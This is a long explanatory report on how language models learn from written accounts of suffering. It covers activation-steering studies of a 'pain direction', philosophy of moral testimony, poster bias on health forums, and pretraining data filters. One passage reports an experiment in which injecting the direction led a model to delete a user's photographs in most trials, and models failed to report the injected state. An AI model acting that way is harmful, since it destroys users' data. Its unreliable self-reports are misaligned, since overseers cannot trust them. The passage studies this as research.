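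Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for such a direction in 25 open models. They wrote sentences about physical pain, grief, humiliation, acting against one's conscience, and repeated failure. For comparison, they wrote others about fear, anger, disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral matters. They subtracted the average list for the second group from the average for the first, then removed patterns that varied widely among the comparison sentences.

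Given one pain sentence and one comparison sentence, the resulting direction would rank the pain sentence higher 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. It did about as well in models that had only been pretrained, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Descriptions of painless injuries scored below the pain sentences but above the other comparison sentences, so the direction mostly follows pain rather than damage to the body. This distinction matters for the woman's post because her legs burn but otherwise feel nothing.

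*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the analysis with static word embeddings, a much simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. These embeddings also separated pain from everyday statements fairly well (82 to 88 percent on the same measure) and gave lower scores to painless injuries. They were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasure (66 to 71 percent). Word statistics therefore capture the basic contrast between pain and everyday statements, but the language models add something to them.

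Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, asked whether the direction also depends on who is in pain. Each sentence in Tagliabue and colleagues' set has a first-person version and a matching third-person version. In three models, Ferrara built a separate direction from the third-person sentences and compared it with the original. The similarity was between 0.63 and 0.73, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so most of the pattern is common to both. But first-person pain sentences scored about twice as high on the original direction as third-person ones. A first-person pain sentence scored higher than a third-person one 80 to 86 percent of the time. For sentences unrelated to pain, the figure was 58 to 63 percent, so the pronoun alone does not explain the difference.

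A model can therefore represent "my legs burn at night" differently from "her legs burn at night", which is some evidence that pretraining preserves the distinction between reporting one's own pain and describing someone else's. This does not show that the model treats the pain as its own. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara, using his own set of insults and threats, found this only in some early and middle layers. In the late layers, the direction responded more when the target was a coworker or the user than when it was the model.

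### Injecting pain

Ferrara then added the pain direction to the models' internal numbers while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. Afterwards he asked them whether anything had changed, and offered five choices: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. The injection also changed the wording of the answers, so a model might have guessed the state from its own text. To check for this, he asked the same question about the same text with the injection removed.

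The models almost never named pain. For the smaller models, Ferrara tested 36 combinations of model, question wording and injection strength, with 120 trials each. In 35 combinations, no trial produced the answer "pain", and in the other, 4 trials did, compared with 3 in the control. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. When Ferrara left the injection on during the question, at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models still named pain at most 1.9 percent of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38 percent of reports about itself, but it did so just as often when judging the tone of a neutral passage that Ferrara presented as someone else's.

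The pattern was still present when the question was asked. From the model's internal numbers just before the reply, a simple classifier could tell injected pain from injected sadness at least 98 percent of the time. After a little extra training, the models named the injected state correctly in every test on new tasks. The injections also affected the models' choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in about 80 percent of trials under injected pain, 29 percent under injected sadness, and never without an injection.

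The "pain" direction seems to capture something closer to shame than to physical pain. Ferrara had Llama complete ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", and injecting the direction at its usual strength produced words such as "guilty" or "worthless" in nine of them. None of the completions, at any strength, contained a word for physical pain.

These results are good evidence that models learn to represent pain from text, including something about whose pain it is, but much weaker evidence about whether a model feels anything. Tagliabue and colleagues define pain by its typical effects, such as avoidance and disruption of normal behavior, and leave open whether a state that fits the definition is conscious. Ferrara also used a similar method to make directions for the ocean, bread and music, and these directions give no reason to think that a model experiences those things.

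The models failed to report a pattern that was demonstrably present and affecting their choices, so their not reporting a feeling does not show that they feel nothing. A report of pain would not settle whether a model feels pain either. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to name several injected states, but not sadness, and the model called injected sadness "pain" in every trial.

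## Can an account teach why something is wrong?

In many first-person accounts, the writer both describes and judges what happened. The woman with the spinal injury reports a burning pain and also blames the consultant for talking across her bed. A reader who can never know how the pain feels might still learn from her that the consultant acted badly, and perhaps why.

In a simpler, invented case, a man with multiple sclerosis applies for a disability benefit. At the interview, the assessor asks him three times, in slightly different words, whether he can get to the toilet alone. She types throughout and rarely looks up. At the end she asks him to stand so that she can see how long he lasts. He gets the benefit. A week later he writes on a forum that the interview was demeaning, that he has hardly slept since, and that he would rather lose the money than go through it again.

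A reader might learn from his post that the interview harmed him, how much it harmed him, and why it was wrong to treat him that way. They could know any of these without the others. A dentist can hurt a patient badly without wronging him. A charity worker may understand why nobody should treat applicants as suspected liars, and still be surprised that half an hour of it made a man sleep badly for a week. Someone else may accept that the interview was demeaning and that the man slept badly afterwards, but not know what the assessor should have done differently.

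### Taking his word for it

The man does not say why the interview was demeaning. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". Suppose that the manager of the benefits office, who has never claimed a benefit, reads the post, believes it, and tells her assessors to ask each question only once. Hills would allow that the manager now knows the interview was demeaning, but not that she understands why. If the reason is that the assessor treated him as a probable liar, the manager understands this only if she believes it and can, in suitable circumstances:

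1. follow someone else's explanation of why the interview was demeaning;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that an interview was demeaning from the fact that the assessor treated the applicant as a probable liar;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason;
5. give the right reason when someone tells her that the interview was demeaning;
6. give the right reason when someone tells her that the similar case was wrong.

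The manager does badly on the fourth ability. Her office also makes applicants bring a neighbor to confirm that they are ill, and she keeps that rule because nobody has complained. Hills compares moral understanding to practical skills such as swimming, which people develop by practice, so being told something is usually not enough to produce moral understanding.

Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit people deserve. In an example from Immanuel Kant, two shopkeepers give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first deserves moral credit. Hills argues that people who do the right thing only because someone told them it was right also fall short, even if they mean well, because they are not acting on the reasons that make it right. But she accepts that some people should rely on others' moral judgment. She discusses the philosopher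 Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he lives with when they call certain men sexist, even if he can't see why.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but argues that they would not understand more by disregarding it. This seems right about the manager, who is more likely to work out what was wrong with the interview if she first believes that something was wrong.

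Sarah McGrath raises a different problem, about how the manager could know whom to believe. The manager can check a recording to find out whether the assessor repeated the question, but she has to use her own moral judgment to check whether the man is a good judge of what is demeaning. McGrath argued in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) that moral testimony seems more suspect than other kinds because moral experts are hard to identify. Sliwa replies in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) that the manager has no independent check on her own moral judgment either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer her judgment to the man's. People also trust each other's eyesight and mathematics without a fully independent check. Sliwa thinks that a hearer needs, at most, reason to believe that the speaker is reliable on the particular question.

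Sliwa gives two reasons why someone else's moral judgment may be better than one's own. One is bias. A girl whose friends are playing pranks on a classmate may be too fond of them to tell whether the pranks are bullying, and thinking harder may not help, because her fondness would influence that thinking too. The other is practice. Sliwa compares recognizing unfairness to reading X-rays, where a doctor has to see many pictures before she can distinguish signs of disease from harmless blotches. Both reasons apply to the manager, who would prefer to believe that her office treats people decently and has never been in the applicant's position.

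Critics of moral testimony often use much stranger examples. In one, a man on a lakeshore phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. In another, a woman becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Sliwa argues that the first case is disturbing because the man doesn't already know the answer, and the second because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so one friend's opinion is not reliable evidence. Neither problem arises when an applicant says that an interview was demeaning. If he wrote that the state should pay disability benefits without any assessment, the second problem would arise, and his post alone would not give the manager a good reason to agree.

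Sliwa therefore has the better case about whether the manager can learn *that* the interview was demeaning. She and Hills are also closer than they seem about whether the manager can learn *why*. Sliwa points out that a speaker can give reasons, such as that an act is wrong because it is cruel. If the man had written "she treated me as if I were lying", the manager could repeat his explanation but might still not connect it with the rule about neighbors. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019), Hills distinguishes transmission, in which a hearer gains second-hand knowledge by believing the speaker, from propagation, in which the speaker's words lead the hearer to first-hand knowledge. The manager would need propagation. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can provide moral understanding when it involves cooperation rather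 than plain deference. The manager could invite the man to her office and ask what bothered him most, but someone who finds his post ten years later could not.

### "That's demeaning to me"

David Borman thinks philosophers have been suspicious of moral testimony because they have considered the wrong kind. In *First-Personal Moral Testimony* (2020), he contrasts third-personal testimony with first-personal testimony, which a speaker could naturally phrase as "that's demeaning to me" or "to us". He argues that people are best placed to assess their own interests, so listeners whose experience differs from the speaker's should accept such testimony. His examples include Native Americans on whether a sports team's name is offensive, and people with Down syndrome and their families on the value of living with it.

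Borman also thinks first-personal testimony helps make moral norms legitimate, so it is more than information for someone else's private deliberation. On this view, a manager who read every applicant's complaint and then wrote new rules alone would still have left the applicants out of writing them. So would a developer who trained a language model on the complaints and asked it to write the rules. The objection is to how the rules were made, so it would apply even if the rules were good.

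Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that when a member of a marginalized group testifies about their marginalized experience, listeners outside the group have a duty to defer unless other considerations override it. They define marginalized groups as those subject to a combination of interpersonal, institutional and structural oppression. In their example, a nonbinary person tells a restaurant owner that marking an all-gender bathroom with a mermaid or an alien is harmful. Pearlman and Williams distinguish believing the speaker from acting on what the speaker says, and think the owner may have a duty to take the sign down even if belief would be inappropriate. The manager could likewise change the interviews while still unsure whether the man was right.

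The word "pure" has two meanings in this debate. Hills calls testimony pure when the speaker gives no reasons. McGrath calls deference pure when speaker and hearer have the same non-moral information. The man's claim is pure in Hills's sense, but the manager's deference would not be pure in McGrath's, because the man knows what the manager doesn't: how the assessor spoke to him and how many such interviews he has had. Pearlman and Williams discuss only cases in which the speaker has more of the relevant facts. Deference is easier to defend in these cases, because the hearer relies partly on the speaker's better knowledge of what happened.

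In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) examines these arguments with an example from his own life. In 2022 he helped to teach a ten-week philosophy course in a men's prison in England. A prisoner he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that the prisoners had not been offered a boiled egg in years. Chamberlain believed him, but still can't fully explain why it was unjust. He suspects the kitchen had sensible reasons. He can imagine that it would be humiliating not to be able to get even a boiled egg, but he isn't sure how humiliating it is during a long sentence. He took Nick's word that there was an injustice without learning how serious it was or exactly what the injustice was.

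Chamberlain argues that marginalized people suffer many related harms, which make each other worse. An act that looks trivial to an outsider can hurt someone badly if it follows many others. For this reason he disagrees with Borman, who thinks that everyone affected by a decision has an equal though different advantage in judging it. In Chamberlain's example, a group of men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. Each side knows something that the other doesn't, but he would trust the women more because they are better placed to understand how the change relates to earlier injustices.

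In the benefits office, the assessor might reply that applicants shout at her and that she finds this demeaning. Borman would want the manager to listen to both on equal terms, while Chamberlain would give the man's testimony more weight. Chamberlain's argument is strongest when used to judge how serious a harm is. A history of similar treatment explains why three questions about the toilet could hurt so much, but it doesn't by itself show that the assessor did wrong by asking them.

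Chamberlain accepts that the duty to defer has exceptions. If Peter's housemates only ever accused men who were not white, he should suspect racial prejudice and investigate further. Someone who defers to any member of a group may also be listening to a person who has never had the experience in question. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, writing in The Philosopher, describes a conversation in which a woman assumed that his experience gave him insight she lacked. He is Black, but he was also a tenure-track professor, and he worried that her deference was a trap.

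Pearlman and Williams think that marginalized people can generally explain why something is wrong, although it is often unfair to demand that they do. Chamberlain disagrees, and doubts that Nick could have explained it. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others described strange but harmless acts to people. Most immediately called the acts wrong, and many could not say why but did not change their minds. Chamberlain admits that Haidt's findings are controversial, but people fairly often feel wronged and can't explain why. If Chamberlain is right, many honest accounts will contain a correct moral judgment without the reason for it.

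### What only the victim may understand

Sometimes a victim can't explain a wrong because nobody has yet developed a concept for it. Carmita Wood was an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist there repeatedly brushed against her breasts and once cornered her in an elevator and kissed her against her will. Wood developed back and neck pains, requested a transfer that never came, and quit after eight years. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the investigator asked why she had left. She was ashamed, and the term "sexual harassment" was not yet available to her. She could not describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office denied her claim.

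Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, uses her case to ask what victims understand that others do not. He thinks that part of what makes sexual harassment wrong is the pain of having to rethink one's life story as that of someone who has suffered it, and that only a victim fully understands what this pain is like. He also argues that only victims can reach a general understanding of the wrong by reflecting on their own experience of it, though many never do because such reflection is difficult and painful. He does not think that suffering one wrong makes people better judges of morality as a whole.

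Vanello distinguishes this from Hills's ability to give and use reasons, and from the ability to see that something is wrong without reasoning about it. People can have either ability without suffering the wrong. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving it. One of Sliwa's examples is George Orwell, who saw the wrongness of capital punishment while watching a hanging. But Orwell was a bystander, and Vanello is interested in what the victim knows.

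According to Vanello, the philosopher Lidal Dror holds that oppression is wrong mostly because of objective facts about how people are treated, which outsiders can learn. Dror imagines Jane, a white woman who knows every fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Jane doesn't know how racism feels to a Black woman, but Dror thinks it implausible that she therefore understands less about how racism works. Dror grants that victims are better placed to know "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt". Briana Toole similarly argues that people come to know an injustice by working with others to develop concepts for it, not through experience alone. She thinks people without the experience can take part in this work.

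Vanello concedes that outsiders can learn to justify beliefs about oppression, notice its subtler forms, and recognize it in new settings. But he objects to treating victims as mere detectors of wrongs, like smoke alarms. A victim can justify her anger by pointing to what the other person did, and in doing so she identifies features that make the act wrong.

Little of this prevents a reader from learning why an act was wrong. If part of the wrong is the pain of rethinking one's life, a victim can say so, and a reader can add it to the other reasons the act was wrong. The reader would still not fully know what the pain is like, and would not have discovered the reason for himself. Vanello describes people who have reflected on being wronged as potential "moral trainers", who can teach others what to look for. If several applicants compared their interviews and concluded that the office was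 making them prove they weren't liars, the manager could learn this from them and then recognize the same fault in the rule about neighbors.

A reader who has only written accounts depends on someone having done that work. Wood's answer on her claim form would have taught nobody about sexual harassment. A learner with thousands of vague accounts might notice what they had in common, as the women who developed the concept did. But those women could question each other about what had happened, whereas a learner from text would have only the details the writers thought worth including.

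### Testing a learner from text

A language model trained on many posts like the man's could learn that such interviews harm people, if enough of the writers are reliable. The model is more like someone who overhears a conversation than the person addressed. Pearlman and Williams hold that a speaker gives the intended hearer an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth, while an overhearer bears the risk of mistaking a joke for a serious claim. Reading more posts would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

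A model might be better placed than Chamberlain to judge how much an interview harms people, because he relied on a single conversation. Many accounts could show that repeated questions hurt more after years of assessments, or that people give up money to avoid another interview. A model could still misjudge the size of a harm if writers in some communities use stronger words than writers elsewhere for the same treatment.

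Moral understanding is harder to establish, because a model might only be repeating a slogan. The fourth and sixth abilities on Hills's list suggest a test. Researchers would write new cases in which matching the words of familiar complaints gives the wrong answer, such as these:

- An airline employee tells a passenger to try walking to the gate before he will lend her a wheelchair. There is no benefits office, and nobody uses the word "demeaning", but the fault is the same.
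- An assessor asks a man the same question three times, after explaining that his illness varies and that she wants to record his worst days as well as his best. The questions are the same, but she is not treating him as a liar.
- An applicant leaves a courteous interview in a rage because the office has correctly refused her claim. She is hurt, but nobody has wronged her. A model that had learned only to associate distress with wrongdoing would blame the assessor.

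For each case, the researchers would ask the model whether anyone had acted wrongly, how serious the harm was, and why. They would then change the case so that the model's reason no longer applied, and ask again. If the model objected to the airline employee because he made the passenger prove her disability, it should stop objecting when he offers the wheelchair at once, but its answer should stay the same if only the setting changes, from an airport to a museum. People who had been through benefits interviews and people who had not would separately judge the same cases. Cases on which the two groups disagreed would be the most informative, because a model that had learned only the outsiders' view would get them wrong.

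A model that judged the cases correctly but explained them badly would lack moral understanding by Hills's standard but might have it by Sliwa's (2017). The same could be true of the man who wrote the post, who recognized that the interview was demeaning but may not be able to say why. A model could therefore explain the wrong better than he can, even if it has never had to think of itself as someone an assessor treated that way. Vanello thinks only the man fully understands that part of the wrong.

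A model could get a perfect score without having learned from first-person accounts, because its corpus would also contain legal judgments, novels and books on ethics. To test whether the accounts made a difference, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, leaving accounts of benefits interviews out of the corpus for one of them, and compare their answers. This is feasible with small models whose training data is public, although removing every relevant account would be hard, since people also mention such interviews in passing when they write about their illness or their rent.

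## Who writes about suffering, and whose text is kept

A language model can learn about benefits interviews only from people who wrote about one on a page that a developer could copy and chose to keep. An applicant who had a courteous interview and got the money has little reason to post about it. So even if every post is honest, the posts together can give a wrong idea of how interviews usually go.

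### Posters, readers and everyone else

Measuring this error requires information about people who don't post, which is usually missing. For *‘I felt less alone knowing I could contribute to the forum’*, O'Connell, Gelgoot and colleagues (2021) collected it by running their own forum. They recruited patients at four fertility clinics in Montreal and Toronto, asked them about their anxiety and stress, and then gave them an app with medical information and a forum. Of the 220 people who used the app, 40 posted on the forum, 66 only read it, and 114 never opened the forum.

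| Use of the forum | People | Average anxiety (0 to 21) | Average stress (0 to 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 40 | 10.00 | 8.63 |
| Only read | 66 | 5.95 | 6.59 |
| Never opened it | 114 | 7.31 | 6.59 |

The average anxiety score for the whole group was about 7.4, so judging the group by its posters would overestimate its anxiety by about a third. When the researchers adjusted for sex, having children, time in treatment and earlier counseling, posters were still clearly more anxious than readers. The difference between posters and people who never opened the forum was less certain (p = 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold). But a developer who trains a model on forum posts doesn't make these adjustments, so the unadjusted difference is the one that matters for a corpus.

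Men made up 50 of the 220 app users but only 2 of the 40 posters, and one man said he had found little support from other men there. Income and education made no significant difference.

Among the posters who answered the questionnaire again after eight weeks, the average anxiety score had fallen from 9.5 to 6.9. The forum may have helped them, or they may have started posting at a bad moment and then returned to their usual state. Either way, a post from the first week may describe a worse time than the writer was having two months later, and it stays online unchanged.

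A Dutch survey found a difference in the opposite direction. *Self-Reported Differences in Empowerment Between Lurkers and Posters* (van Uden-Kraan, Drossaert and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 528 members of online groups for breast cancer, arthritis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Of these, 109 had never posted. On a scale of mental well-being with an average of 50 in the general US population, members who only read scored 37.7 and those who posted scored 40.5. Judging these groups by their posters would make the members seem slightly better off than they were. Only 52 of the members who never posted completed that scale, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 528 suggests.

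Differences between the two settings could explain the opposite results. The Canadian forum was new, and trained volunteers who had experienced infertility themselves answered posts, so people had a good reason to post when they felt bad. In the Dutch groups, many posters were regulars. 64 percent of them visited every day, compared with 27 percent of readers, and 38 percent said they came to enjoy themselves, compared with 14 percent of readers. The Dutch readers had also received their diagnosis more recently (3.7 years earlier on average, against 5.4 for posters), so more of them may still have been adjusting to it. Neither study tested these explanations, but they suggest that distress leads people to post where posts are mainly requests for help, and matters less where posting is part of established members' daily routine.

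Other research is just as mixed. *The Impact of Participation in Online Cancer Communities on Patient Reported Outcomes* (van Eenbergen, van de Poll-Franse and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. In one, posters tended to be more positive than readers, and in another, readers reported better day-to-day functioning than posters. The differences between users of these communities and non-users were more consistent, with users mostly younger and better educated. Participants in most of the studies were about 50 on average, whereas at least 70 percent of Dutch cancer patients are 60 or older at their first diagnosis. Fifteen of the studies were about breast cancer communities. A developer correcting for these differences could not assume that people online are more distressed than everyone else.

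### How large the error can be

If researchers knew everyone's chance of posting, they could calculate the error exactly:

*average among posters = true average + Cov(state, chance of posting) ÷ mean chance of posting*

The "state" is whatever they want to measure, such as anxiety. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if people with more of the state are more likely to post, negative if they are less likely, and zero if there is no tendency either way. The formula works because each person's weight in the posters' average is proportional to her chance of posting. That average is therefore the mean of state times chance, divided by the mean chance, and the mean of a product of two quantities equals the product of their means plus the covariance between the quantities.

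Suppose 300 of 1,000 people with an illness are in distress. If 10 percent of the distressed people post and 2 percent of the others do, there are 30 distressed posters and 14 other posters, so 68 percent of posters are in distress, compared with 30 percent of everyone with the illness. The formula gives the same answer when distress is scored as 1 and its absence as 0. The mean chance of posting is 0.044 and the covariance is 0.03 − 0.30 × 0.044, or 0.0168. The average among posters is then 0.30 + 0.0168 ÷ 0.044, which is 0.68.

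If the two rates were swapped, only 6 of 76 posters, or 8 percent, would be in distress. A larger corpus does not help in either case. With a million people and the original rates, 68 percent of the 44,000 posters would still be in distress. Knowing the rates would help, because counting each distressed poster ten times and each of the others fifty times gives back the original 300 and 700. But nobody knows these rates for the web as a whole.

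Some people also write much more than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Health Care Social Media Use From Different Stakeholder Perspectives*, studied 138,161 messages from forums about lung cancer, breast cancer and diabetes on the health site MedHelp. A program sorted the members into patients, carers and "specialists" by phrases typical of each group, such as "my left lung", "my husband" and "hope this helps". The specialists, who seem to have included experienced patients as well as professionals, were 7 percent of the members but wrote about 60 percent of the messages. Members classed as patients averaged 1.5 messages each.

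The formula can account for this if the expected number of posts replaces the chance of posting. If each distressed poster in the example wrote five posts and each of the other posters wrote one, 91 percent of the posts would come from people in distress.

This kind of error distorts what a model learns about how common an experience is more than what it learns about the experience itself. A model trained on complaints about benefits interviews could overestimate how many interviews are demeaning and still learn what makes one demeaning. It would learn less about how an assessor can ask the same questions decently, because few applicants who were treated decently would have written anything.

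### People who rarely write

For some people, the chance of posting is close to zero, so there are hardly any accounts to count more heavily.

Lung cancer kills more people than breast cancer, but in Lu and colleagues' data the lung cancer forum had 2,416 members and the breast cancer forum had 25,619. In the lung cancer forum, carers wrote more messages than patients (1,607 against 1,378). The researchers also suggest that some of those classed as patients were people with a cough or wheeze who worried it might be cancer. A model that learned about dying of lung cancer from this forum would learn largely from patients' husbands, wives and children.

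Very poor people are unlikely to write blogs, because many lack a phone, quiet time or much schooling. Accounts of extreme poverty often come from people who have since escaped it, or from charities and journalists who met people living in it.

Many prisons forbid or restrict prisoners' internet access. Nick's complaint about boiled eggs reached print because Chamberlain, who was teaching in the prison, wrote it down.

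**People with severe cognitive impairment.** A person in the early stages of dementia can describe what it is like to forget a grandchild's name, but a person in the late stages usually can't. If care home staff are rough with a woman who has advanced dementia, the only written account may come from those staff, or from a daughter who did not see it.

**Speakers of little-written languages.** A woman may tell the story of her illness to her family many times and never write it down, because hardly anyone writes in her language. If she posts it in English or French, she is limited to the words she knows in that language.

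These gaps affect moral knowledge more than the errors in the numerical example do. When accounts of distress are overrepresented, the training text still includes accounts from both groups. If nobody in a situation writes, the text may describe a wrong only through outsiders, or not at all. People in these groups are also often under other people's control, so they may suffer wrongs that outsiders rarely see.

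### From the forum to the corpus

Even people who do post may post where developers can't read what they write. Developers collect web pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, and a crawler normally can't enter a group that requires a login. O'Connell and colleagues' forum was confidential, and participants said this made them more willing to use it. Van Uden-Kraan and colleagues could not see inside six of the Dutch groups because they were private. Some of the most candid accounts may therefore be missing from the collected text before any filtering starts.

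Developers then filter the pages the crawler has copied. A **quality filter** can be a set of simple rules or a trained scorer, and the Olmo 3 team used both. A scorer's ratings depend on the good and bad examples that developers train it on. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes how to rebuild the scorer that Google used for its PaLM model. The good examples come from Wikipedia, old books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the bad examples are a sample of ordinary web pages. Each set has 250,000 texts. A post about a spinal injury gets a low score if its wording is more like ordinary web pages than like an encyclopedia or a novel, even if nobody has judged the post to be bad.

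A **language filter** estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, usually English, and drops pages below a threshold. If a nurse in Manila writes about her mother's stroke in a mix of English and Tagalog, an English filter may remove the page even though an English speaker could follow most of it.

A **toxicity filter** is meant to remove hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful text. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of multilingual models, describes one that scores pages by how predictable they are to a language model. Accounts of abuse are at particular risk because a filter that responds to wording can remove them along with the text it was meant to catch. A frank description of a rape uses many of the same words as violent pornography, and a woman writing about her husband's abuse may quote his threats.

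### Whose pages earlier filters removed

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how filters treat different people, though it concerns an earlier generation of corpora. The researchers used 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They worked out who ran each site from that page and applied ten quality and language filters to another page from the same site. For most filters, they looked at the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages, so a group that a filter treated like everyone else would lose about 10 percent of its pages.

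A filter that favored text resembling Wikipedia removed about 20 percent of the pages by people who described themselves as a "momma" or a dental assistant. Quality filters trained on examples also removed slightly more pages by people in low-prestige occupations. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a second language, but language filters also misidentified English text as another language when it contained many foreign names.

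Nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations' pages. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many advertised products. A page's topic usually affected its quality score more than whether an individual or an organization ran the site, or where they were located.

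People who describe themselves on their own websites probably differ from people who post on patient forums under screen names. The study also tested each filter separately, whereas developers use several together. Still, its results don't support the idea that filters remove writing because it is personal.

### Forums and blogs in newer corpora

Of the two newer filters that Wettig and colleagues compared, one cut the share of forums and blogs and the other raised it. The filters also differed in how many pages they kept about social life, which includes family, friends and relationships. These pages made up 4.8 percent of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, cut their share to 1.3 percent, while the other filter reduced it only to 4.4 percent.

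Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mixture of pages that would give small models the best scores on two tests. For MMLU, which consists of exam-style questions, the best mixture had almost no pages about social life (0.1 percent) and more than six times the original share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the best mixture had 6.1 percent social life pages. Both mixtures contained more personal blogs than the original corpus. So even a developer who optimizes for exam questions may keep plenty of blogs but drop most of those about a marriage or a death in the family. Neither test measures knowledge of what people say about their own lives, and a developer who used a test that did might choose a different mixture.

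Ettinger and colleagues limited this effect in Olmo 3 by dividing web pages into 24 topics and ranking their quality within each topic, so a page about a divorce is ranked against other pages about relationships rather than against physics lectures. They also removed PDF documents that linked medical or other sensitive information to a particular person, unless the document was of a type meant for the public. This rule would keep a published memoir about an illness but remove a hospital letter about it, which protects patients whose records ended up online by accident.

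A few projects collect personal accounts deliberately. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a dataset of 2.8 million Reddit posts, 368,000 blogs, 673,000 tweets and 1.7 million reviews. Its developers excluded blogs without first-person pronouns and counted a text as high quality only if it contained detailed personal experiences, inner thoughts and social behavior. The woman's post about her spinal injury would do well by this standard, unlike an encyclopedia article. Another language model first rewrote the texts, removing anything not in English and replacing private details with invented ones. It then labeled each text as harmful or harmless, and the developers kept only those labeled harmless. This filter could remove accounts of violence from a dataset designed to capture human experience.

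Developers may not need to filter so strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that three common rules, each used alone, leave between 28 and 50 percent of the text, while a standard set of rules leaves 13 percent. It also describes tests of looser filters and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient". If this holds for the largest models, developers could keep many more personal accounts without making their models noticeably worse at other things.

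Copyright can exclude accounts that every filter would have kept. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus containing only public-domain and openly licensed text, which anyone can reuse. Most people never put an open license on their blog or forum posts, though users of some sites, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, agree to one when they post. Public-domain text is mostly old or published by governments, so it often describes illness and poverty as officials or nineteenth-century authors saw them. The corpus's developers also set a very low quality threshold for web pages, so the few openly licensed personal pages are more likely to stay in.

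Other developers pay for access. In 2024, Reddit announced agreements that allow Google and OpenAI to use its posts. Such agreements are with the company that runs the site, not its users, and they do not guarantee that a person wrote each post. They also favor large sites, so a volunteer who runs a forum for four hundred people with a rare disease is unlikely to receive an offer.

The formula for posting can include these later steps if each person's chance of posting is multiplied by the chance that her page survives and by the number of times training repeats it. In the earlier example, 30 of the 44 posters were in distress. Suppose each wrote one post, and a toxicity filter removes only the 15 most graphic accounts of distress. Of the 29 remaining posts, 52 percent come from people in distress, which is closer to the true figure of 30 percent than before. Training on these posts would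 give the model a more accurate estimate of how common distress is, but less information about how severe it can get.

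## How story conventions shape accounts of illness, abuse and poverty

People who write about what happened to them usually follow a familiar story form, which they have learned from other written accounts and from how people talk about illness on television and at funerals. *Waiting Narratives of Lung Transplant Candidates* quotes the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, who thought that sick people draw their plots and metaphors from "cultural and personal models". A language model trained on these accounts learns from both the experiences and the conventions used to describe them.

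### Three ways to tell an illness

In *The Wounded Storyteller* (1995), the sociologist Arthur Frank sorted sick people's stories into three types. He had earlier written a book about his own heart disease and cancer, according to NYU's medical humanities database. To see how the types differ, suppose a bus driver's kidneys fail and he spends eleven months on dialysis, attached three times a week to a machine that cleans his blood.

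He could tell this as a *restitution* narrative. *Clinical realism* gives the plot of such a narrative as "Yesterday I was healthy, today I'm sick, but tomorrow I'll be healthy again."

> My kidneys failed in January. I had eleven months of dialysis, then my sister gave me one of hers. By spring I was driving the 43 bus again.

In a *quest* narrative, the teller believes that he gained something from being ill.

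> I'd driven past that hospital for years without looking at it. Dialysis taught me to sit still and talk to strangers. Now I run a phone line for people who are just starting.

In a *chaos* narrative, nobody is in control and one event does not lead to the next.

> The alarm goes and it's the tube again, and my sister rings about the rent, and I'm not allowed the water, and the depot wants a letter, and the doctor who was doing the letter has left. Then it's Thursday and I'm back in the chair.

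All three could be true of the same man, but he would be unlikely to write the last one in his worst week. Frank writes, in a passage that Seba.health's *Illness Narratives* reproduces, that people "truly living the chaos cannot tell in words", because anyone who can turn the chaos into a story already has some grasp of it.

Listeners add to the difficulty. The health humanities journal Synapsis (2024) quotes Frank's remark that someone whose events have no coherent sequence "is not understood as telling a proper story". Nurses and relatives hear such chaos stories fairly often but seldom write them down, so InSight+'s *Learning from wounded storytellers* (2026) overstates the problem when it calls the chaos story "impossible to tell and equally impossible to hear".

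The bus driver will probably be able to describe the chaos of his fourth month only after it has ended. He will write about it in the past tense and put it in the middle of his story, before the transplant or the phone line. Most written accounts of chaos therefore come from people for whom it ended. People still living through it may manage only a few broken lines, which a filter that removes short or repetitive pages could discard.

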